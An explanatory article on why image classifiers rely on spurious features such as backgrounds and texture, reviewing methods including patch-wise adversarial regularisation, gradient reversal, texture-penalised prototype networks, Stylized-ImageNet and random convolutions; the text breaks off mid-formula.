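# Training models to use high-level features so that they hold up on new data

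## What it means for a model to rely on the wrong feature

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "sea turtle" or "tortoise", to a picture. Engineers collect labeled pictures and run a training procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The procedure does not specify which aspects of a picture the finished program, called a model, will use. A model that scores well on pictures like its training pictures can therefore fail on others, and researchers have proposed many training methods to try to prevent this.

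*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduces the problem with the example of telling a tortoise from a sea turtle. A person can use the shell, which is domed in a tortoise and flat in a sea turtle, or the feet, which are short and bent in a tortoise and webbed like fins in a sea turtle. The background usually works too, because people mostly photograph sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land, but it would be misleading in a photo of a tortoise in the sea.

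A *feature* is any property of the input that a model can compute and use to predict the label, such as the curve of the shell, the webbing of a foot, or the amount of blue in the picture. A *core feature* is one that the people who set the task want the model to rely on. A *spurious feature* predicts the label in the training data, but the model should not rely on it, usually because it may not predict the label in other data. In this example, the shell and feet are core features and the background is spurious. Both definitions depend on what people want from the model, and the literature also contains several competing formal definitions.

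A spurious feature can still be useful. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Spawrious* that people use context all the time. They say the harm starts when the context alone triggers a label although the object is absent. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) documented such cases for classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Pictures of a bird feeder with no hummingbird were classified as "hummingbird", even when the correct label was "bee".

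### Why ordinary training picks the background

Ordinary training goes by the name of *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). Given n training examples, each an input x with a label y, ERM looks for the model f with the smallest average loss,

(1/n) · Σ loss(f(x), y),

where the loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The formula counts how wrong the predictions are. It has no term for how the model arrived at them.

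Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs, 500 of turtles and 500 of tortoises. The background fits the animal in 950 of them, and the other 50 show 25 turtles on land and 25 tortoises in the sea. Shape is harder to read, since shells sit half under water and grass hides the feet, so suppose the best available shape rule gets 900 photographs right. The background rule makes 50 mistakes and the shape rule makes 100, so ERM selects the background rule.

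Letting the model use both features does not fix the problem. If the two rules err independently, the background shifts the odds between the animals by a factor of 0.95/0.05 = 19, and the shape shifts them by 0.90/0.10 = 9. When the two conflict, the odds are 19 to 9 in favor of the animal that the background indicates, a probability of about 68%. The best-fitting combination therefore follows the background in every conflict and makes the same 50 mistakes as the background rule, though it is more confident when the features agree.

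Now change how often the background fits the animal:

| Background fits the animal in | Accuracy, background rule | Accuracy, both features combined | Accuracy, shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of photographs (training data) | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| 50% (no link) | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 5% (link reversed) | 5% | 5% | 90% |

The lower two rows are *out-of-distribution* (OOD) data, which come from a different probability distribution than the training data. A test set held back from the original 1,000 photographs would not reveal that the model relies on the background, because the background matches the label just as often there.

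The average also hides failures within the training data. A *group* is the set of examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature, such as photographs of tortoises in the sea. The background rule gets every photograph right in two of the four groups and every photograph wrong in the other two. Its *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, is therefore 0%, even though its average accuracy is 95%.

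Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, ran an experiment with almost this structure. They took MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and trained networks to classify each digit as 0 to 4 or 5 to 9. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a model that uses only the digit's shape can be about 75% accurate at most. They also coloured each digit red or green. The training data had two *environments*, each a part of the data collected under one set of conditions. Colour matched the label in 80% of one environment and 90% of the other, but in only 10% of the test data. A network trained by ERM was 87.4% accurate in training and 17.1% in the test. The same kind of network trained on greyscale images was 73.5% accurate in training and 73.0% in the test. Removing colour therefore lowered training accuracy by 14 points and raised test accuracy by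 56, but it required knowing that colour was the feature to remove.

The design guarantees this kind of collapse, because the random flips make the core feature weaker than the spurious one. With realistic images, models usually lose only part of their accuracy. Lynch and colleagues generated photo-like images of four dog breeds at three levels of difficulty. Each breed appeared against its own typical background in 97% of its images in one training environment and 87% in the other. In the test, the breeds appeared against backgrounds that had belonged to other breeds, except that corgis at the middle level stood in snow, which no breed at that level had in training. A classifier that used only the background would score zero at the easy and hard levels, and at most 25% at the middle level, if it guessed every corgi correctly. ResNet18, a small network pretrained on ImageNet, scored between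 65.7% and 72.2% with ERM across the three levels, so it was clearly using the dog as well. In a harder variant, where pairs of breeds share pairs of backgrounds in training and exchange them in the test, its accuracy fell to 47.0% on the worst split.

If background and shape predicted the training labels equally well, the loss would be the same whichever one the model used. The model's choice of feature would then depend on the *inductive bias* of the method, which is whatever leads it to one solution among those that fit the data equally well. *Simplicity bias*, the tendency of neural networks to use the simplest features that predict the label, is one such bias. It would probably favour a blue background over the shape of a shell.

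Models with far broader training still depend on context. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) tested multimodal models, which take pictures and text together. For each kind of object, the researchers had GPT-4 propose things that often appear beside it, then used an object detector to rank photographs by how clearly each of these cues was present. They then asked the models whether they could see the object. Qwen3.5-9B, a model released in February 2026, recognised objects from 100 ImageNet classes in 97.0% of photographs with the cue and 83.3% without it. For GPT-4o-mini on COCO, a set of everyday scenes, the figures were 88.0% and 67.6%. The cues also led GPT-4o-mini to report objects that were absent, which it did in 11.2% of COCO photographs with the cue but not the object, compared with 1.4% of those with neither.

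These gaps probably overstate how much the models rely on the cues, because Hosseini and colleagues kept the cue with the largest gap for each class, and a photograph without the usual surroundings may be difficult in other ways. However, they compared their rankings with random ones and found that chance does not explain the gaps. The tested models are also small. Still, naming the misleading cue in the prompt did not remove the dependence in three of the open models, which suggests that it is not just a result of how the question is worded.

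### Four meanings of "high-level"

Saying that models should use "high-level" features, such as the animal's build rather than blue water, is ambiguous because the literature uses "high-level" in at least four ways.

In one sense, a feature is wrong if it covers too small a part of the image. Wang and colleagues want classifiers to rely on "global concepts" such as the outline of a shell, which a model can derive only by combining information from several regions of the image, rather than on local features such as a patch of skin.

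Another is position in the network. A convolutional network processes an image in successive layers. Units in the first layers respond to a few neighbouring pixels, and later units combine the outputs of earlier ones. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) measured what single units respond to, using images labelled for 1,197 visual concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they took the image areas where its response was in the top 0.5% and compared them with the areas marked for each concept. The unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap was more than 4% of the total area the two covered. This threshold is lenient, but Bau and colleagues report that comparisons between networks were stable at other thresholds. In AlexNet, an early network with five convolutional layers, colours and textures dominated the first two layers, and more detectors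 for objects and parts emerged in the fifth. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) found the same ordering in ResNet50v2, a more recent network.

"High-level" can also mean abstract, meaning that the feature stands for a concept such as "animal" rather than a colour or an edge. Scale, depth and abstraction tend to rise together in image networks, so authors easily switch between these meanings. Wang and colleagues, for example, describe moving their method from the first layer to the second both as related to enlarging the patch and as considering a higher level of abstraction. In text, the three need not rise together. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) write of "low-level correlations" between labels and simple features, including single words. For instance, the word "cat" is correlated with the label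 "contradiction" in SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence contradicts another. A cat is a fairly abstract concept, but the correlation is low-level because it depends on only one word.

The remaining meaning is causal relevance, where the feature is part of what makes the label true. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that causal relationships in images hold between the real-world concepts the camera captured, not between pixels. On this view, changing the animal's build could change what animal it is, but draining the water around it could not.

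The sea behind a stray tortoise is high-level in several of these senses, yet it has no bearing on whether the animal is a tortoise. It is large in scale, since it fills most of the picture, and abstract, since "sea" names a kind of place. It may well be detected late in the network, because *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) found detectors for whole scenes, as well as for objects and parts, in the fourth and fifth layers of AlexNet. A method that favours large, late and abstract features could therefore leave the model's dependence on the sea unchanged, or even strengthen it. The webbing on a turtle's foot, by contrast, is a core feature even though it is small enough to fit in a patch.

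Depth can still be a useful hint, since the sea is also blue in every small patch, so an early layer can detect it. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) reports an experiment with cows and birds on grass or water. When the training set tied each animal to a background, test accuracy was 59.9%. When the set contained equal numbers of every combination of animal and background, accuracy rose to 80.2% and the network's predictions settled in later layers, so the spurious feature was the shallower one, at least in that dataset.

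It is clearer to use "high-level" only for features that combine much of the input or represent an abstract concept, and "core" for features that are relevant to the task.

### Whether training can push, and who says where

Researchers studying such methods repeatedly ask whether training can push a model toward high-level features that hold up on new data, and who or what decides which features to push it away from.

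The usual way to push a model toward a different feature is to add a *penalty*, a term that raises the training loss when the model predicts in a particular way. In the invented example, the background rule made 50 fewer mistakes than the shape rule, so a penalty equal to more than 50 mistakes for any use of the background would give the shape rule the lower loss. The penalty is easy to calculate once the formula identifies the background, but identifying it takes *domain knowledge*, information about the task that the pairs of pictures and labels do not contain.

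*Salient ImageNet* (2021) used crowd workers to identify spurious features. For each feature, which was a single unit of a network, workers saw images that strongly activated it, with the relevant pixels highlighted. They judged whether the highlighted area was part of the main object, a separate object or background. A feature was labeled spurious if the majority chose separate object or background, which happened for 160 of 1,160 features. The procedure works for features that occupy a specific part of the image, but the paper acknowledges that it may miss signals such as gender or race, which don't.

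Researchers disagree about what makes a feature the wrong one to rely on. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined how 287 papers justify calling a correlation spurious. Of these papers, 44% cited failure to generalise to new data, 36% irrelevance to the task, 28% social or ethical harm and 18% unlikeness to human judgement, with some giving several reasons. Only 4% used a causal definition. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness reflects what developers intend more often than any property of the data. The reasons can also conflict. If turtles were always photographed in the sea, a model that recognised them by the background would generalise to new photographs, even though the background is irrelevant to what the animal is.

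People sometimes want a model to keep a correlation. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) use the example of asking who is president of the United States. At the time, "Joe Biden" was a sensible answer if the question gave no other context, but a wrong one if it specified 2019. A model without that association would avoid the error about 2019 but lose the default answer. Schwartz and Stanovsky therefore argue that removing all such correlations from training data is undesirable.

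Newer methods automate part of the choice. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses *fine-tuning*, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset, to make a model forget an association. According to the paper, most such methods assume that someone can specify directly what the model should forget. In one variant of the paper's own method, a language model proposes suspicious cues and a detector finds them in the images. But the researchers decided before running either program that objects are evidence and backgrounds are not.

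## Penalising what small image patches can predict

Researchers can also let the penalty's formula determine which features count as spurious, so that nobody has to judge individual features or pictures. Wang and colleagues did this in 2019 with *patch-wise adversarial regularisation* (PAR), which penalises an image classifier if a small patch of the picture is enough to predict the label. Three of the four researchers had already worked on a narrower target, texture.

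### Removing a hand-chosen texture statistic

Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out*, assumed that texture should not affect the label, and looked for a measurement that captures texture and little else. They chose the *grey-level co-occurrence matrix*, which counts how often two shades of grey occur side by side. If the picture has 16 shades, the matrix G has 16 × 16 entries, and for horizontal neighbours

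G[k, l] = the number of pixels of shade k whose right-hand neighbour has shade l.

Fine black and white stripes give high counts for black next to white, and a smooth surface gives high counts for pairs of equal shades. The matrix does not record where in the image a pair occurs, so it contains little information about an object's outline. To check this, the researchers mixed four datasets of digits and trained classifiers that saw only the matrix. The classifiers identified an image's dataset 95.2% of the time (guessing would give about 25%), but its digit only 16.4% of the time (guessing would give about 10%).

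Their training method, HEX, removes whatever texture can explain from the network's predictions. The network computes texture features, using a trainable version of the matrix, alongside its ordinary features. For a batch of training images, let F_A be the class scores based on both kinds of features, with one row per image and one column per class, and let F_G be the scores based on the texture features alone. HEX trains the network on

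F_L = F_A − F_G (F_Gᵀ F_G)⁻¹ F_Gᵀ F_A.

The subtracted term is the best linear prediction of F_A from F_G, as in ordinary linear regression. F_L is therefore the part of F_A that the texture scores F_G cannot linearly predict. To classify new images, HEX sets the texture features to zero.

In one test, the researchers placed cartoon faces in front of backgrounds that were correlated with the facial expression in training but not in the test. As they strengthened the correlation, most methods lost accuracy, while HEX stayed relatively stable. It did less well on photographs of office objects from three sources. Accuracy rose from 11.2% to 14.7% when the test photographs came from Amazon, but fell from 40.5% to 34.3% when they came from a digital camera and from 40.0% to 37.8% when they came from a webcam. Wang and colleagues point out that the camera and webcam pictures have similar backgrounds,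 so a model that ignores the background loses useful information. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

The matrix also picks up a little of the digit's shape, and HEX removes that too, which slightly lowers accuracy on ordinary MNIST. The texture part of the network may also learn nothing useful during training. HEX then has nothing to subtract and behaves like the plain network.

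### Gradient reversal

HEX needs a formula that measures the unwanted information. The alternative is to train a second classifier to find that information and train the network to make that classifier fail. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) introduced a simple way to do this, called *gradient reversal*, in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*.

The goal was to train a classifier that works on both labelled images from one source, such as computer-generated pictures, and unlabelled images from another, such as real photographs. The network has a feature extractor whose output goes to a label predictor and to a domain classifier, which predicts which source the image came from. If even a well-trained domain classifier cannot tell the sources apart, the features have similar distributions in both, and a label predictor trained on one source has a better chance of working on the other.

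Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. Both classifiers train in this way. The feature extractor's parameters θ_f follow a different rule:

θ_f ← θ_f − μ (∂L_y/∂θ_f − λ ∂L_d/∂θ_f).

Here L_y is the label predictor's loss, L_d is the domain classifier's loss, μ is the step size and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The minus sign before λ makes the extractor raise the domain classifier's loss while it lowers the label predictor's. With a plus sign, the extractor would lower both losses.

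Ganin and Lempitsky implemented the rule with a layer between the extractor and the domain classifier. The layer passes the features on unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ during backpropagation. Standard training software can handle the rest of the training.

### One classifier for every patch

PAR uses gradient reversal with a side classifier that predicts the label itself from one small patch of the image at a time. If that classifier succeeds, the later layers can rely on the same patch features without learning the shape of the whole object. PAR therefore trains the early layers to make the classifier fail.

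A convolutional layer turns an image into a grid of m′ × n′ locations, with a vector of c numbers at each. In an early layer, each vector depends only on a small patch of the image. The method then works as follows:

1. The early layers, g, with parameters δ, turn the image X into this grid of vectors.
2. The remaining layers, f, with parameters θ, use the whole grid to predict the label y.
3. A side classifier, h, with parameters φ, predicts y from the vector at each location (i, j) separately, giving m′n′ predictions per image.
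4. Training lowers the loss of f and of h as usual, but gradient reversal changes the early layers so that the loss of h goes up.

All locations share the same h. This saves parameters and helps h find a predictive pattern wherever it occurs, since a patch of fur can appear anywhere in a photograph. In its basic form, h is a single layer with one weight for each combination of the c numbers and the k classes, plus k constants.

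Written as formulas, PAR solves two problems together. For the main network, it minimises over δ and θ

E[ l(f(g(X; δ); θ), y) − (λ / m′n′) · Σᵢⱼ l(h(g(X; δ)ᵢⱼ; φ), y) ],

and for the side classifier, it minimises over φ

E[ (λ / m′n′) · Σᵢⱼ l(h(g(X; δ)ᵢⱼ; φ), y) ].

E is the average over the training examples, l is the loss, and g(X; δ)ᵢⱼ is the vector at location (i, j). Dividing by m′n′ turns the sum over locations into an average and keeps it on the same scale as the main loss. The first formula subtracts this average, so training pushes the early layers to make the side classifier do badly. The later layers' parameters θ do not appear in that term, so the penalty affects them only through the features they receive.

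The invented tortoise photographs, in which the background is right 95% of the time and the shape 90%, show how strong the penalty must be. Suppose that every patch reveals the background, no single patch reveals the shape, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. At its best, the side classifier has an average loss of 0.20. If the early layers erase the background, the side classifier can only guess, and its loss rises to 0.69, which improves the penalty term by 0.49 · λ. However, the full network can no longer use the background either, so its average loss rises by 0.21, from 0.12 with both features to 0.33 with shape alone. Erasing the background therefore lowers the total loss when λ is above about 0.42.

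Wang and colleagues also tried three variants. PAR_M replaces h with a three-layer network that can detect more complicated patterns. PAR_B gives h a 3 × 3 block of neighbouring locations instead of one, so h uses a larger area of the image. PAR_H applies the penalty to the second layer instead of the first. In each case, they trained the network normally before switching on the penalty.

In tests on altered MNIST digits with penalty strengths λ from 0.01 to 100, smaller values tended to work better. On ImageNet, λ = 1 was too strong unless the training steps were much smaller, and too strong a penalty usually damaged accuracy within the first few passes through the data.

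### Altered photographs, paintings and sketches

PAR's main tests used three kinds of images, including those in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on the normal photographs and tested it on four altered versions: greyscale, negative colours, and two made with filters that change the texture.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) introduced the second dataset, PACS, in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*. They considered existing benchmarks too easy because these contained only photographs, so they collected 9,991 photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven classes: dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person. Each of the four styles is a *domain*. A model trains on three domains and is tested on the fourth. They found that accuracy was on average 20.2 points lower on an unseen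 domain than on a familiar one, compared with 10.0 points lower on an older benchmark of photographs.

PACS has only seven classes, so Wang and colleagues built a larger test, ImageNet-Sketch. It contains 50,000 black-and-white images, 50 for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the class name, took 100 results per class, and removed irrelevant ones by hand. Where fewer than 50 remained, they added flipped and rotated copies. A model trains on ImageNet photographs and is then tested on the sketches.

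The PACS and ImageNet-Sketch results below are for AlexNet, already an old network in 2019. All figures are accuracies in per cent. For ImageNet-Sketch, an answer counts as correct only if the network gives the right class the highest score of the 1,000.

| Test | Plain network | HEX | PAR | Best of the three variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, average of four alterations | 63.9 | 63.6 | 66.3 | 66.5 (PAR_M) |
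| PACS, average of four domains | 67.0 | 70.2 | 71.3 | 72.1 (PAR_H) |
| PACS, sketches only | 54.0 | 56.3 | 62.6 | 64.1 (PAR_H) |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 12.0 | 12.9 | 13.1 | 12.9 (PAR_M) |

On CIFAR-10, PAR improved on the plain network by 4.0 points on one of the texture filters and 3.4 on negative colours, but only 0.4 on greyscale, where that network already reached 87.7%. PAR also beat DANN, the gradient-reversal method of *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), which averaged 62.0% even though it had access to unlabelled test images during training.

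With the penalty, the side classifier's accuracy at predicting the label from a single patch fell from about 20% to about 15% on normal CIFAR-10 test images. Guessing would give 10%, so the penalty removed about half of the classifier's advantage over guessing. A new classifier trained on the finished features might predict the label more accurately, because the early layers were trained only against this one.

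Accuracy rose most on the PACS sketches, by 8.6 points, compared with 4.0 on cartoons, 3.6 on paintings and 0.9 on photos. Wang and colleagues note that sketches are the only domain without colour. A model trained on the other three domains can learn to predict the class from colour, which is visible in any patch but doesn't help with sketches. The larger gain on sketches therefore fits PAR's purpose of making models rely less on what small patches can predict.

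The size of the PACS gain is less certain. The 67.0% for plain AlexNet is the figure Li and colleagues had published, and the text of the PAR paper reports a 2% improvement from adding the penalty, about half of the difference in the table. Some of the gain may therefore come from other differences in training. With a competing method's training recipe, which included turning some images grey, PAR averaged 73.1%, while the competing method itself averaged 73.4% and did better on sketches. Later methods scored much higher. *Frustratingly Simple Domain Generalization via Image Stylization* (2020) reports PACS averages between 76.6% and 85.3% from restyling the training images, although scores from different networks are not directly comparable.

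PAR improved accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by only one percentage point, the net result of correctly classifying 1,617 images that AlexNet got wrong and misclassifying 1,098 that AlexNet got right. PAR correctly classified a stethoscope that AlexNet had labelled a hook and an Afghan hound it had labelled a mop, which suggests that AlexNet had relied on a curve or on the texture of the fur. AlexNet correctly classified some keyboards that PAR labelled crossword puzzles. These are selected examples, and the explanations are guesses. PAR also trained for five more passes through ImageNet, and the paper does not mention a control with the same extra training but no penalty.

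### When the telling detail is small

PAR penalises any feature that lets a small patch predict the label, whether it is in the background or on the object itself, like the webbing on a turtle's foot. Because PAR averages the penalty over locations, the penalty should be larger for a cue that fills the picture than for one confined to a few patches, such as the webbing. It would be small for a harbour that is recognisable only from the arrangement of boats, water and quay.

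Wang and colleagues justify the focus on patches by arguing that, for the classes people usually care about, the larger structure of the image determines the label. This is domain knowledge about a certain kind of picture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, measured what networks use in different fields by suppressing shape, texture and colour separately. Models for everyday photographs depended mostly on shape, but medical models relied more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture. This does not prove that models should use these features, but texture may well be the main difference between an orchard and a meadow seen from above, and a penalty on local texture would then remove a core feature.

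*PatchGen* (2026) starts from almost the opposite assumption to PAR. It assumes that a subset of an image's patches contains all the image's information about the label, and that the relation between this subset and the label is the same in every domain. The method then learns which patches to emphasise. Both assumptions can hold if the subset has many patches and none is informative on its own. But if one patch is enough to determine the label, PatchGen would be trained to keep the information that PAR is trained to remove.

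PAR's results also don't show whether the network learned to use the whole object. One reason to expect that it would was the claim in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) that such networks classify by local texture instead of global shape. Burgert and colleagues dispute this and find that the networks rely mainly on local shape, such as a short piece of an outline. A network that switched from colour to pieces of outline could do better on sketches without combining information from across the picture.

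A more direct test is to cut an image into a grid and shuffle the pieces, which preserves the detail inside each piece but destroys the overall shape. *The Shape of Events* (2026) applied this test to a network trained on images with altered textures, a method meant to make networks use shape. The network's accuracy fell much as an ordinary network's did, so it did not depend more on the overall shape. PAR's published experiments do not include a shuffling test.

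Wang and colleagues acknowledge that when local patterns do predict the label, PAR may not improve accuracy on data like the training set, and can reduce it. They have no rule for choosing between the variants and advise users to rely on their understanding of the problem. The choice matters because PAR_H was the best variant on PACS but averaged 62.9% on the altered CIFAR-10 images, one point below the plain network. Users have little basis for choosing if they don't know how new images will differ.

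Wang's (2021) thesis, *Toward Robust Machine Learning by Countering Superficial Features*, describes a pattern behind many such methods, in which researchers first identify features that mislead the model and then force the model to ignore them. PAR automates the second step. Its designers did the first themselves when they decided that small patches were the problem.

### Texture-penalised prototype networks

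PAR is now mainly of historical interest, and models trained on captioned images have since scored several times higher on ImageNet-Sketch. Researchers still use gradient reversal to discourage reliance on texture. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (Anilkumar Girija, Hoemann and colleagues, September 2026) combines it with a different kind of classifier in the *texture-penalised prototype network* (TPPN).

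During training, their method either leaves each image unchanged or applies one of three changes: blur, speckle noise or a random shift in colour. The side classifier predicts which of the four versions it has received, rather than the label, using features from the last stage of a ResNet-50, averaged over the image. Gradient reversal trains the network to make this prediction impossible. The idea is that a network whose features no longer carry information about blur or noise will also depend less on natural texture.

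The main classifier compares the image with five *prototypes* per class, which are learned vectors that stand for typical parts of an object. The network measures how similar every location is to each prototype, then averages the scores of the best-matching half of the locations so that background areas have less influence. For the first 10 passes through the data, training adjusts the prototypes and the other new parts while the ResNet-50 stays fixed. All parts then train together for up to 30 passes with the penalty, whose strength rises gradually from 0 to 1.

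The researchers trained the model on 20,000 ImageNet photographs from ten classes. They tested it on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. In 450 of these pictures, both the shape and the texture belonged to the ten classes. In another 300, only the texture did, so no correct answer was available, and the researchers counted how often the model chose the class of the texture.

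| Model | Chose the shape | Chose the texture | Chose neither | Chose the texture on an unknown shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 19.1% | 55.1% | 25.8% | 70.3% |
| ResNet-50 with the penalty | 19.1% | 48.2% | 32.7% | 56.7% |
| Prototypes without the penalty | 16.2% | 62.8% | 21.0% | 73.4% |
| TPPN (both) | 29.8% | 29.7% | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.8% | 39.8% | 26.4% | 54.7% |

The penalty alone made ResNet-50 choose the texture less often, but the model gave more answers that matched neither texture nor shape instead of choosing the shape more often. Only the full TPPN recognised more shapes, and it still chose neither the shape nor the texture in about 40% of pictures. On normal photographs, TPPN was 98.2% accurate, compared with 99.1% for ResNet-50.

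The comparison with ViT-B/16, a transformer network, is uneven. That model had been trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the researchers mapped its predictions onto the ten classes without retraining it. They ran TPPN with five random seeds, but most of the comparison models only once.

It is also unclear how much of TPPN's improvement comes from the penalty. The version without the penalty is a snapshot from the end of the first phase, before the ResNet-50 had any training on the new task. The full model had both the penalty and further training on blurred, noisy and recoloured pictures, and that training might reduce the use of texture by itself. A fairer control would go through the same second phase with the penalty's strength set to zero.

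The noise test has the same problem, because speckle noise was one of the changes used to train TPPN. With heavy speckle noise added to the conflicting pictures, TPPN recognised the shape in 48.1% of cases and the plain ResNet-50 in 34.9%. Anilkumar Girija and colleagues leave a test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes to future work. Many of those classes are similar breeds or species, and fur and feather patterns may be necessary to tell them apart, so a penalty on texture could reduce accuracy by more than the 0.9 points it did with ten classes.

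## Removing texture from the training images

Researchers can also leave the loss unchanged and alter the training images so that texture no longer predicts the label. If a program gives each photograph a randomly chosen texture and keeps the label, ERM gains nothing by using texture. Training on altered copies of the data is called *data augmentation*. Someone still has to decide what to randomise, just as someone had to decide what PAR would penalise.

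Suppose that colour and surface pattern in the invented tortoise photographs reveal the background, which matches the animal 95% of the time. If a program restyles half of the photographs at random, the background cue is right for 95% of the untouched photographs and 50% of the restyled ones, or 72.5% overall. The shape rule is right 90% of the time, so it now makes fewer mistakes. However, a flexible network could learn to tell the two halves apart and use the background only in the untouched photographs, so restyling some of the images makes the cue less useful but doesn't rule it out.

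### Stylized-ImageNet

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues restyled all of ImageNet for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used a fast style-transfer program called AdaIN, which passes a photograph and a painting through a network and gives the photograph's features the painting's statistics:

X̂ᵢ = σ̂ᵢ · (Xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ + μ̂ᵢ.

Xᵢ is the photograph's i-th feature map, which holds one feature's values across the image. μᵢ and σᵢ are its mean and standard deviation, and μ̂ᵢ and σ̂ᵢ are the painting's. The program then turns the changed features back into an image. The mean and standard deviation contain no information about position, so replacing them changes colours and brushwork but leaves the layout mostly intact. The researchers restyled each photograph once, with a painting drawn at random from a collection of 79,434, and named the result Stylized-ImageNet.

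To check whether the local cues were gone, they trained BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that process the image only in small patches and cannot relate distant parts to each other. The figures are top-5 accuracies, the percentage of images for which the right class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet, tested on Stylized-ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet | Trained on Stylized-ImageNet, tested on ImageNet |
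|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 16.4 | 79.0 | 82.6 |
| BagNet, 33 × 33 pixel windows | 86.4 | 4.2 | 48.9 | 53.0 |
| BagNet, 9 × 9 pixel windows | 70.0 | 1.4 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

A network limited to very small windows of the image reached 70.0% accuracy on ordinary photographs but only 10.0% on restyled ones, so restyling removes most of the useful information in tiny patches. It removes less from slightly larger patches. A network that can only add up evidence from 33 × 33 windows, each covering about 2% of the image, still reached 48.9% on restyled images.

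A ResNet-50 trained on restyled images transferred much better to photographs than one trained on photographs did to restyled images. Features that work without the original texture also work when it is present, but the features learned from ImageNet mostly failed once the texture changed.

### The cue-conflict test

The same researchers devised a test of whether a network relies on shape or texture when the two conflict. The conflicting pictures used to test TPPN, such as the cat with elephant skin, come from this test.

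The researchers collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, both from 16 everyday categories. For animals, the texture was usually skin or fur. For many man-made things, it was many of the same object side by side, such as dozens of bottles. The researchers then put the textures onto the objects with a style-transfer program slower than AdaIN. They avoided AdaIN so that a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet would not have an advantage from having learned AdaIN's quirks. They left out 80 of the 1,280 resulting pictures because the shape and texture belonged to the same category.

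*Shape bias* is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either cue:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

Shape bias is the percentage of answers that match a picture's shape rather than its texture, excluding answers that match neither. A network that scores below 50% has a *texture bias*. People scored 95.9%, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%, though many of the pictures were hard for both people and networks. Training ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%.

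Geirhos and colleagues also argued that shape bias makes networks more robust, because noise, rain or snow easily distort local texture but leave an object's shape fairly stable. They tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur and frost. They also used it as part of an object detector, which has to locate objects as well as name them.

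| ResNet-50 trained on | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Detection score (higher is better) | Error score on damaged photographs (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2 | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6 | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 76.7 | 75.1 | 73.8 |

Combining the two datasets clearly helped, but the second row fits the explanation poorly. The network in that row had a shape bias of 81%, yet its detection score was no better than the ordinary network's and its error on damaged photographs was slightly higher. It handled noise better and most kinds of blur worse. Its lower accuracy on undamaged photographs partly explains this, so the comparison does not refute the explanation, but it suggests that something other than shape bias caused the gains in the third row. Further training on ordinary photographs then undid more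 than half of the improvement on damaged ones.

### Random convolutions

Restyling a dataset takes a collection of paintings, a separate network and a lot of computation. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions*, found a much cheaper way to randomise texture. A convolution computes each output pixel as a weighted sum of a small window of the input. Networks normally learn the weights, but this method draws new random ones for each image:

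1. Choose a window size k at random from 1, 3, 5 and 7.
2. Draw k × k × 3 × 3 weights, Θ, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/(3k²). There are three input and three output colour channels.
3. Replace the image I with the convolved image I ∗ Θ, or blend the two as αI + (1 − α)(I ∗ Θ), with α drawn evenly between 0 and 1.
4. Train on the result with the original label.

Each output value is a sum of 3k² products. If the input values have mean 0 and variance 1, each product has variance 1/(3k²) and the sum has variance 1, so the new image has about the same overall contrast as the old one.

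The method preserves shapes because it applies the same weights everywhere. Two spots on the same patch of fur have similar surroundings, so their outputs are similar, and the patch remains a recognisable region with a new colour and pattern. The method loses details smaller than the window. A 1 × 1 window only changes colours, while a 7 × 7 window also destroys fine detail, so the window sizes determine what the method treats as texture.

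Xu and colleagues also added a penalty for inconsistent answers. The network classifies three random versions of the same image, giving class probabilities y¹, y² and y³ with average ȳ, and the training loss includes

λ · Σⱼ KL(yʲ ‖ ȳ),

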